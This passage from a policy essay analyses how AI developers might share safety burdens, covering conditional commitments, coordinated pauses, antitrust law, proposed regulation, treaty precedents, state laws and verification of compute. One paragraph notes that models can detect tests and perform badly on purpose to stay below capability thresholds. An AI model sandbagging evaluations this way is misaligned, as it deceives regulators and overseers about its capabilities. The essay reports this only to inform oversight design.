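The same thing can happen by mistake. Suppose all three have the clause and none has lowered its safeguards, but A wrongly concludes that C is at 4. A drops to 7, B responds by dropping to 8.5, and C drops to 7.75. If nobody goes back up, all three drift down to 7. Even if each also had to rise whenever its rivals' average exceeded its own level, they would settle at 8, because by the time A discovers its error, the others really have lowered their safeguards. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore valuable. Developers could also let any relaxation expire after, say, three months unless they confirm the rival's shortfall again, so that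 a mistake doesn't become permanent.

The test of whether a change "meaningfully" increases the overall risk offers weak protection when several companies use it. Suppose each company ignores a 10% increase in risk. After eight such increases, each measured from the higher level left by the one before, the risk has more than doubled, though no company made a change it considered meaningful. Companies could prevent this by measuring every change from one fixed starting point.

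### Pausing when anyone finds a danger

A commitment can also depend on what another developer discovers. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a company's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, the company should pause work on it and notify others developing similar models, directly, in public or through a third party. Those companies should then pause too. Researchers then find out why the model failed and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

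The pause would cover training, new releases and the publication of related research. Companies would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They can do this only if they have kept the weights private, so Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models.

Under ordinary if-then commitments, the leader reaches the dangerous capability first and waits alone. A coordinated pause would solve this problem by letting the leader keep its place. The leader would then have less reason to hide a bad test result, although it would still lose revenue during the pause and might prefer not to test at all. Its rivals would want to know exactly which models count as similar, since a result from another laboratory could stop their work. Alaga and Schuett leave open that definition and the level of danger that should trigger a pause, and companies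 would disagree most on these points.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make the other companies stop.

| Version | What makes the others pause | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore it, especially if few people have heard of it |
| Joint agreement | The companies' promises to one another | Antitrust law |
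| Shared auditor | Each company's contract with the same auditor | Companies that don't hire the auditor are free to continue |
| Legal duty | The law | A legislature has to act, and foreign developers may be out of reach |

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is easier to agree on that principle than on a threshold, and the survey question didn't cover whether a company should pause because of a rival's model.

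### What antitrust law allows

Alaga and Schuett name antitrust law as a major obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could easily count as one. Safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court answered that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

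Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors to slow down, because an industry allowed to coordinate for the sake of safety could also coordinate to delay safety measures. In 1969, the US government accused the large car manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled the case by promising not to.

The Sherman Act's ban applies to agreements, so a company can decide on its own to wait. This may be partly why AI companies announce promises one after another instead of signing a contract. But a public conditional offer still carries some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its rival to collude. On a call with investors, Valassis had described how it would raise prices and compete less aggressively if its rival did the same. "We will pause if you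 pause" has a similar form, although its purpose is very different and no court seems to have considered such an offer from an AI company.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third-party auditor could help avoid some of the antitrust difficulty. Each company would sign a separate contract with the auditor, who would notify the others if one company's model failed a test. Some risk would remain, because courts sometimes find that competitors have colluded through a go-between. Companies can reduce that risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, and by agreeing on tests and incident reports instead of release dates. If a law requires every developer to pause, the companies don't need an agreement to do so.

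### A law that binds every developer

Amodei argued for such a law in his essay of 30 November, which also disclosed Anthropic's training delay. thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". He wants the law to cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes what those companies would have to do.

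Developers would assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. They would disclose serious incidents. The government or testers it licenses would examine the models, and an agency could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and the agency could extend that period.

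Amodei also wants the law to control the pace of development directly. According to UA.News, he considers limiting the computing power that companies use to increase capabilities, but prefers to bar them from training or deploying models above a given capability level without matching safeguards. The agency would set the levels. States could still pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

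Under a binding rule, B doesn't have to guess what A would do alone, as it does with the matching offer. Suppose the law requires 6 units from A and 4 from B. A would gain 0.94 by cutting back to 2 units if B complied, and B would gain 1.96 by buying none if A complied. A fine of 2 would deter both if the agency always caught violations. If it caught them half the time, the fine would have to be about 4.

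Companies might accept the waiting period if a law required it, even if they would refuse to adopt it alone, because their rivals would have to wait too. The rule would still affect companies unequally, because it would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, and a company might escape it by improving its models in many small steps. The agency could prevent this by adding up all the improvements since the last waiting period.

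thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would have enough force. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. Anthropic itself, he points out, wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy as its real one. Testing may not help much either, since the leading companies already test their models and the question is what happens after a bad result. Amodei's answer to that is the agency's power to block a model, which gives the reports and tests a consequence. Critics also object that such a law would favour the companies that are already ahead.

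Another weakness of rules that depend on capability is that a model could stay below a legal threshold by performing badly on purpose. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already deals with this by assuming the highest score the model could plausibly have reached. An agency could adopt the same rule, but companies would then argue about what is plausible.

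### OpenAI's shared limits

Altman and Brockman's proposal of the same day would also apply to the whole industry, but through a series of capability levels rather than a law. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level. The first requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

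OpenAI would define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance on average has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, partly because their models may divide text into pieces differently. If a rival's model assigns the same probability to a whole passage but divides it into twice as many pieces, its perplexity is the square root of 8, or about 2.8, so it looks far more capable even though it is no better. Companies could fix this by calculating perplexity per character, but they would still need a common test that none of their models had seen in training.

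OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their figures. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its products much more capable without crossing a limit. OpenAI proposes using other tests as well, which would help if the companies could agree on them.

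The larger gap is enforcement, since Altman and Brockman didn't explain who would impose the limits or what would happen to a company that passed one without permission. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had been somewhat more specific in September, calling for common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents, and American leadership on national and international standards. Common measurements would also be useful under Amodei's law, because an agency has to measure a capability to enforce a limit on it.

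A US law would not bind developers in China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker than it sounds because the American lead is large, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on what others do. If he would still refuse, no commitment from China could change his position.

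### What a company can do before a law exists

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sequence that can begin before Congress acts. A company first publishes who has the power to stop a model, what would make them use that power, and whether the decision would hold if competitors continued. Later, a contract gives an outsider the power to stop the model, and eventually a law makes the arrangement permanent. Publishing these facts reveals no technical secrets and doesn't slow the company down, so the company loses little by going first.

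Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from referees in sport to trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision started as an agreement among banks and only later became law. The comparison is encouraging, but most of the fifty safeguards survived. People tend to forget rules that one party adopted and nobody copied, so the list can't show how often others follow when one party adopts a rule.

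It would be particularly useful to ask how the clauses in today's safety policies depend on what competitors do. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published exactly which actions by a rival would lead them to do less, they could see whether one company's lapse would lead the others to do less too. They could also state what more they would do if their rivals did more.

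## Setting terms for developers and states that join late

A developer that offers to do more if others join also needs terms for those who accept late. It first has to choose a baseline, the date or level from which everyone measures a required cut. Suppose developers A and B each used 100 units of compute for capability research last year, and A has since cut its use to 80. Both now agree to cut by 20%.

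| Baseline | A may use | B may use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's level | 64 | 80 |
| Last year's level | 80 | 80 |

If they measure from today's level, A ends up with 16 units fewer than B only because it acted first. If they measure from last year's level, A has already done its part and B has to catch up.

A developer that expects an agreement will take the baseline into account before anyone signs. If the agreement requires a 20% cut from whatever each developer is using at signing, every unit that A gives up beforehand lowers its later allowance by 0.8 units. A therefore does better to wait, and better still to increase its use first. If B raises its use from 100 to 125 before signing, the cut only brings it back to 100.

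Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the United States similarly got no credit for acting early. In 1978 it had banned most spray cans containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then also common in refrigerators. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) acknowledges that some countries had already acted against CFCs, but the treaty required industrialised countries to cut from their 1986 levels. European countries could therefore make some of their cuts by giving up spray cans, which the United States had mostly done already.

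An older baseline rewards early cuts but works badly when compute use is growing fast. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 20% cut from last year's level leaves a developer with a fifth of what it uses today. A company founded last month would have no allowance. A common floor or ceiling avoids both problems. If every developer has to devote 25% of its compute to safety research, a developer that already does so has nothing more to do, no matter when it started.

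Delays need a different kind of credit. If Congress ordered every company to postpone its next training run by eight weeks, Anthropic could ask to count the six weeks it has already waited. Counting them would encourage other companies to act before they have to, but every company has some past delay that it could relabel as a safety measure. To prevent that, Congress could open a register now and promise to credit only delays that companies record there in advance.

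### What a latecomer gains by staying out

Suppose A and B have bought ten units of safety, the best total for the two of them, and can't take them back. Developer C then arrives, and gains 5 ln G from a total of G units. The best total for all three is 15, and if they divided the whole cost in proportion to benefit, C would pay for the five extra units.

C already gains 11.5 without paying anything. If it joined, the five extra units would add only 2.0 and cost it 5, so it would lose about 3.0. A and B would gain 4.1 between them from the extra units, so they could cover C's loss and still be better off. They could also offer C something that only members get, such as chips or the use of a testing centre, or make staying out more expensive.

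| Terms for C | Argument for them | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same duties from the first day | C's models can do as much damage as anyone's | C has saved the cost of all the earlier years |
| A grace period | C needs time to hire staff and build safeguards | C can race in the meantime |
| Lighter duties while C is small | Fixed costs are hardest on small companies | A small company can still cause a catastrophe |
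| Heavier duties | Waiting no longer pays | C may stay out |

Late signatories of the White House's voluntary commitments could easily accept the same duties as the first seven companies because those duties were light. When the burden is heavier, it matters why a company is late. Heavier duties are much easier to defend for a company that saved money at the others' expense by refusing to join for three years than for one that was founded last month and had no chance to join.

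### Extra time, money and a penalty

The Montreal Protocol gave latecomers more time because rich countries had released most of the CFCs and poor countries wanted refrigerators too. *Article 5* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme, lets a developing country postpone its cuts by ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year and stays within that limit during the delay.

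Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country's later cuts start from its average CFC use between 1995 and 1997, years that were still in the future when countries negotiated the treaty. A country could therefore get a larger allowance by using more CFCs in those years, just as B did by expanding to 125 units. The treaty limits this by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person.

In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund through which industrialised countries would cover the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such help. Under Article 5, a developing country that can't comply because it received too little money or technology can report this, and the other parties can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the report. The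 latecomers' duties therefore depend partly on whether the early members pay.

The treaty also penalized states that stayed out by requiring members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them. But the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), exempts any non-member that the parties find to be in full compliance and that has submitted its data. A state could therefore avoid the penalty without signing. An AI agreement that restricts chip sales to outsiders could include the same exception for a laboratory that lets inspectors in.

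Newer rules in Article 5 cover hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. They give developing countries two timetables.

| | Earlier group | Later group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline years | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Use may not exceed the baseline from | 2024 | 2028 |
| Final limit | 20% of the baseline from 2045 | 15% of the baseline from 2047 |

A country in the later group can end up with a slightly larger allowance by waiting, even though its group must make a deeper percentage cut. If the country's use grows by 10% a year, a baseline set four years later is 46% higher, and 15% of that baseline is about 22% of the earlier one. This calculation leaves aside a fixed amount that both groups add to their baselines.

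A ten-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage depended on the total amount of gas, and a country using 0.3 kilograms per person added little. But one AI developer with a ten-year exemption could cause a catastrophe by itself. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years. A grace period for AI should last months and cover audits and paperwork, not the safeguards on a dangerous model.

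Money would also achieve less for AI than it did for CFCs. A factory that switched from CFCs to a substitute could still sell refrigerators, but a state that gives up the most capable AI may lose military power that no fund can replace. Trade limits could work for advanced chips, because very few factories make them, but they would be much harder to enforce for models, which are files that people can copy and send across borders.

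### A higher price for later members

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has often demanded more from later members than from its founders. Under Article XII of its founding agreement, a state joins on terms "to be agreed" with the WTO, so existing members can ask for whatever the applicant will accept.

China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In its accession protocol, it gave up export taxes on all but 84 products, although the general rules let members tax their exports. For 12 years, it allowed other members to restrict imports of its goods on easier grounds than usual. For 15 years, it let them use special methods to decide whether its exports were unfairly cheap. It also accepted a yearly review of its compliance for eight years.

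The existing members had a reasonable case for charging more. They had been trading tariff cuts since 1947, and a new member benefits from those cuts at once. A developer that joins a safety agreement late has likewise benefited from research that others paid for. If taking part costs 1 a year and C joins three years late, an entry charge of 3 would cancel the 3 it saved by waiting.

This charge is hard to enforce once C is late. A and B would then rather waive the charge than have C stay out, and C knows this. A and B would therefore have to set the charge before anyone is late and make it hard to waive, perhaps by putting it into law.

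The WTO can set demanding entry terms because it can withhold secure access to its members' markets. A safety agreement has less to withhold, since C benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins. In the example, C already loses 3.0 by joining on ordinary terms. An entry charge of 2 would raise the loss to 5.0, so membership would have to bring C some other benefit worth at least 5.0. AI developers also do not have 15 years to negotiate.

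### A cut-off date in the past

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, sets different obligations for states depending on whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article IX defines those that had as nuclear-weapon states, which are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They have to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for giving up their weapons. Any other state can join only if it has no nuclear weapons.

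The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, regardless of when it joins. France and China therefore still qualified when they joined in 1992. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined in 1991.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could rush to test a bomb in time. An AI agreement that exempted existing frontier developers from a ban would need a past cutoff date for the same reason. If governments announced that only companies with a sufficiently capable model by next December could continue, companies would race to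 build one before the deadline.

States that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a similar bargain for AI, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. Cash doesn't work as well in the model. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard can foresee that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to catch up.

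Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that when coming first is worth a great deal, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Their result also suggests that A and B should pay C only as it delivers its five units.

A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect from far away, but developers reach the AI frontier gradually and by no agreed measure. The group of leading companies also changes quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and three years later it signed the White House Accord alongside OpenAI and Google. A cut-off date at the start of 2023 would have shut xAI out and permanently protected the older companies from a competitor. Sharing discoveries is also harder with AI, because one that makes a model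 better at fixing software may also make it better at breaking into computers.

### Existing models and small developers in current law

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers of newer models must comply from the start, although the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only on 2 August 2026.

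Some developers can't make an old model fully compliant, for instance because they kept poor records of its training data. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Commission's guidelines don't require these developers to retrain the model if that isn't feasible, but they must disclose what information is missing and justify the gap.

This extension rewards companies for releasing a model early, whether or not they were early to accept a safety obligation. A company could have rushed out a model in July 2025 to qualify, but it would have gained little because companies replace their leading models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the extension. The EU does offer a "reduced burden" to companies that sign and follow its voluntary code of practice, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models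 start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

The Act is more lenient with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 111 originally set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 but now sets it at the date the rules begin to apply. When the EU postponed the rules, it therefore also exempted systems that companies launch during the delay. The exemption gives companies a reason not to redesign old systems, even to make them safer.

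Three American states base their rules on size. *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of California's bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its developer has the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, use the same numbers.

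| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers publish a safety framework from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty for a violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

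California's start date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from their own bill in response to opposition, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

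A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the penalty sections for these duties in New York and Illinois cover only large developers, so a small developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a civil penalty under those sections.

Illinois also gives a growing company 90 days to arrange its first audit. Suppose a start-up releases a frontier model in January 2028 and earns $600 million that year. The law classifies developers by the previous year's revenue, so the start-up becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor from 1 April. Its model could be in use for well over a year before the law requires an audit. Only three months of that delay come from the grace period, and the rest comes from the revenue test.

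The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal that would close part of this gap. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would bring in a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, which would escape the full duties under the state laws.

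### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that safety rules help the companies that ask for them. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* (2026) summarises his charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about "companies seeking regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the regulated industry. Sacks also warned in August that voluntary standards could become compulsory rules that disadvantage open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

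The economic argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Suppose audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.015% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in the summer of 2026. It is 2% for one earning $500 million and 50% for one earning $20 million.

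There is little evidence about the actual costs. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 commentary in Fortune, cites Harvard researchers who found that tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs would turn a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This would only happen if the start-up already spent a tenth of its revenue on compliance. The commentary also says California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, which is a tenth of revenue only for a business with sales of about $160,000. Neither figure measures the cost of the frontier AI laws.

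Amodei had already defended Anthropic's approach to regulation in August, in reply to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and he pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs, and for less capable models. This is a good answer as far as the state laws are concerned, because a start-up earning $20 million has few duties under them, and none if it trains no frontier model. Even the Start-up in the earlier three-developer example, with $10 billion in revenue, would have 20 times the threshold amount.

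Kahn accepts that larger companies probably find compliance easier, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is less useful for judging how many AI developers would survive, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

Sacks has a stronger case against an agency that must approve models before release, which he thinks would create long queues. If each review took three months, an established company could keep selling its approved models while it waited, but a new company with a single model would have no income. A size threshold wouldn't help a new company whose first model is large enough to need approval. The agency could reduce the harm by committing to a deadline for each review and by reviewing first-time applicants before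 others.

Exempting small developers also reduces safety. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also expects dangerous models to need less compute over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The state laws would not count the new model as a frontier model.

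Regulators can update the thresholds, and California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year. But those changes take effect only if legislators adopt them, and lawmakers removed a clause from the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition directly. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability. A small developer with a dangerous model would then have the same duties as a large one, which would bring back the problem of fixed costs.

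A regulator could solve much of this problem by requiring small developers to meet the full safety standard without making them bear the full cost. New York and Illinois already make large developers share the cost of administering their laws. They could extend that charge to pay for testing any small developer's model that might be dangerous, much as industrialised countries paid for substitutes for CFCs in developing countries.

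This would not satisfy Sacks if the tests kept open models from being published. But a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, so testing after a grace period or in a later audit would come too late. Open models need testing before release, no matter how small the developer is.

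## Counting commitments that cannot be verified

Every way of dividing the burden depends on knowing what each developer has done. A can't credit B for 4 units, stop after a missed step or add to C's share for three years of absence unless someone can find out what B and C did. Much of this work happens in buildings outsiders can't enter, on models they haven't seen. Verification, in which outsiders check that a developer did what it promised, is easy for some burdens and close to impossible for others.

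### What outsiders can check in 2026

| Burden | What outsiders can find out | What can stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published policies and reports | Whether they exist and what they promise | Whether staff follow them |
| Access for evaluators | Who got in, and for how long | What the company kept from them |
| Large training runs | Where big data centres are and roughly how much power they use | What the chips are computing |
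| Security of model weights | Very little without inside access | Most defences, and their weak points |
| Research effort | Publications and hiring | Small experiments |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Almost nothing without inside access | Which models staff use, and for what |

Access is easier to check than most burdens because evaluators can say how much they got. OpenAI agreed to give the biosafety group SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI could still truthfully take credit for outside testing, although SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work.

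Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A million H100s would fill about a hundred 10-megawatt data centres, and satellites start to miss sites below that size.

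Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. Training tends to draw high, steady power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for tests based on power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is part of newer work that measures the electric current flowing to the chips. It cites a set of recordings in which training runs are hidden among work declared as serving customers, the kind of cheating such a test has to catch.

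*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different check, in which an outsider would record the time and a hash of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the data did. The developer may later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. It could keep its secrets unless somebody questioned its account, but the scheme is still a proposal.

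Research effort is harder to check than computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the technical improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company that wants to confirm its ideas still needs more chips, which makes it easier to notice.

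Inspectors may do better by watching people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. His list of 28 possible measures includes interviews, resident auditors and statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions. It also has rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. These measures work because a secret project needs many people to keep quiet. They will work less well if AI systems do most of the research, since a company can easily copy an AI system, and the system may have no one to report violations to.

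Internal use of unreleased models leaves even fewer traces. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but no customer or rival would notice if it waited only three. Evaluators with access like METR's could probably find out from internal records, but without such evaluators the public has to take Anthropic's word.

Governments can check even less of what happens in other countries. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing AI. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that Washington may not even have the information it would need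 to pass on, because neither US federal law nor the White House Accord specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government.

### How doubt changes what B contributes

Suppose A promises 6 units and B can't check. B thinks A is equally likely to provide all 6 or none, and it has to choose its own amount, b, before it finds out. Another unit is worth 4/(6 + b) to B if A keeps its promise and 4/b if A doesn't. B buys until the average of these values equals the price:

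½ × 4/(6 + b) + ½ × 4/b = 1.

B provides about 2.6 units as insurance against A cheating. It would provide none if it were sure A would keep its commitment, and 4 if it were sure A would cheat. The expected total is 5.6 units, 3 from A and 2.6 from B, compared with 6 if B trusted A completely.

| Chance that A keeps its promise, according to B | B buys | Total if A keeps it | Total if A breaks it | Expected total |
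| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 6.0 | n/a | 6.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 0% | 4.0 | n/a | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A little doubt about A's promise slightly raises the expected total, because B's insurance more than covers the expected shortfall. B is still worse off. If A has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, B's expected net gain falls from 7.17 to about 6.0, because there is a 10% chance that the two developers have less than one unit between them.

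B's insurance also gives A a reason to cheat a little. If B has provided 2.6 units, A needs only 3.4 more to reach the 6 it wants for its own protection. A can raise its net gain from 6.92 to 7.36 by quietly providing 3.4 instead of 6. B's doubt can therefore cause part of the shortfall B was worried about.

A reciprocal partner does more when it expects others to do more, so it responds to doubt in the opposite way, by doing less. Suppose B gives two-thirds of what it expects from A. B gives 4 units if it is sure that A will provide 6, but only 2 if it thinks A is equally likely to provide 6 or nothing. The expected total then falls from 10 to 5.

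A selfish B may also do less when the work is a weakest-link measure such as security. In the earlier security example, if B believes A's promise to reach level 4, it will match it. But if B thinks there is an even chance that A will stay at level 1, any security B adds above level 1 may be wasted, and it does best to stop at level 2. Doubt is particularly harmful here because outsiders can check so little of a company's security.

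### How unchecked claims distort the shares

Suppose A and B have agreed to provide 6 and 4 units. A provides its 6 and publishes all of the work. B provides 1 unit and falsely claims to have spent another 3 on internal security. A appears to carry 60% of the burden but actually carries 86%, or 6 of the 7 units provided. A rule that adds this year's shortfall to B's obligation for next year won't help, because the record shows no shortfall.

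B has a reason to prefer this kind of burden from the start. When developers negotiate their shares, a developer that plans to cheat will offer to do the work nobody can inspect. An honest developer that is best at security will then have trouble getting credit for it, because its offer looks the same as the cheater's.

Late committers have a related problem. B can promise 4 units on the condition that A provides 6, but if B can't check whether A has done so, it has to take A's word or refuse. OpenAI's policy of relaxing safeguards only after it confirms that a rival lacks comparable ones has the same weakness. OpenAI can easily see that a rival has released a model but will rarely be able to see how the rival protects it internally, so it must either leave the clause unused or accept weaker evidence than it promised to require.

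### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House had no system for checking compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check it from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

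| Company or group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Apple | 13% |
| The seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| All 16 companies | 53% |

These scores measure public disclosure, so they don't show directly whether companies kept their promises. A company that protected its models well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero on security. But Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct seemed to contradict it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

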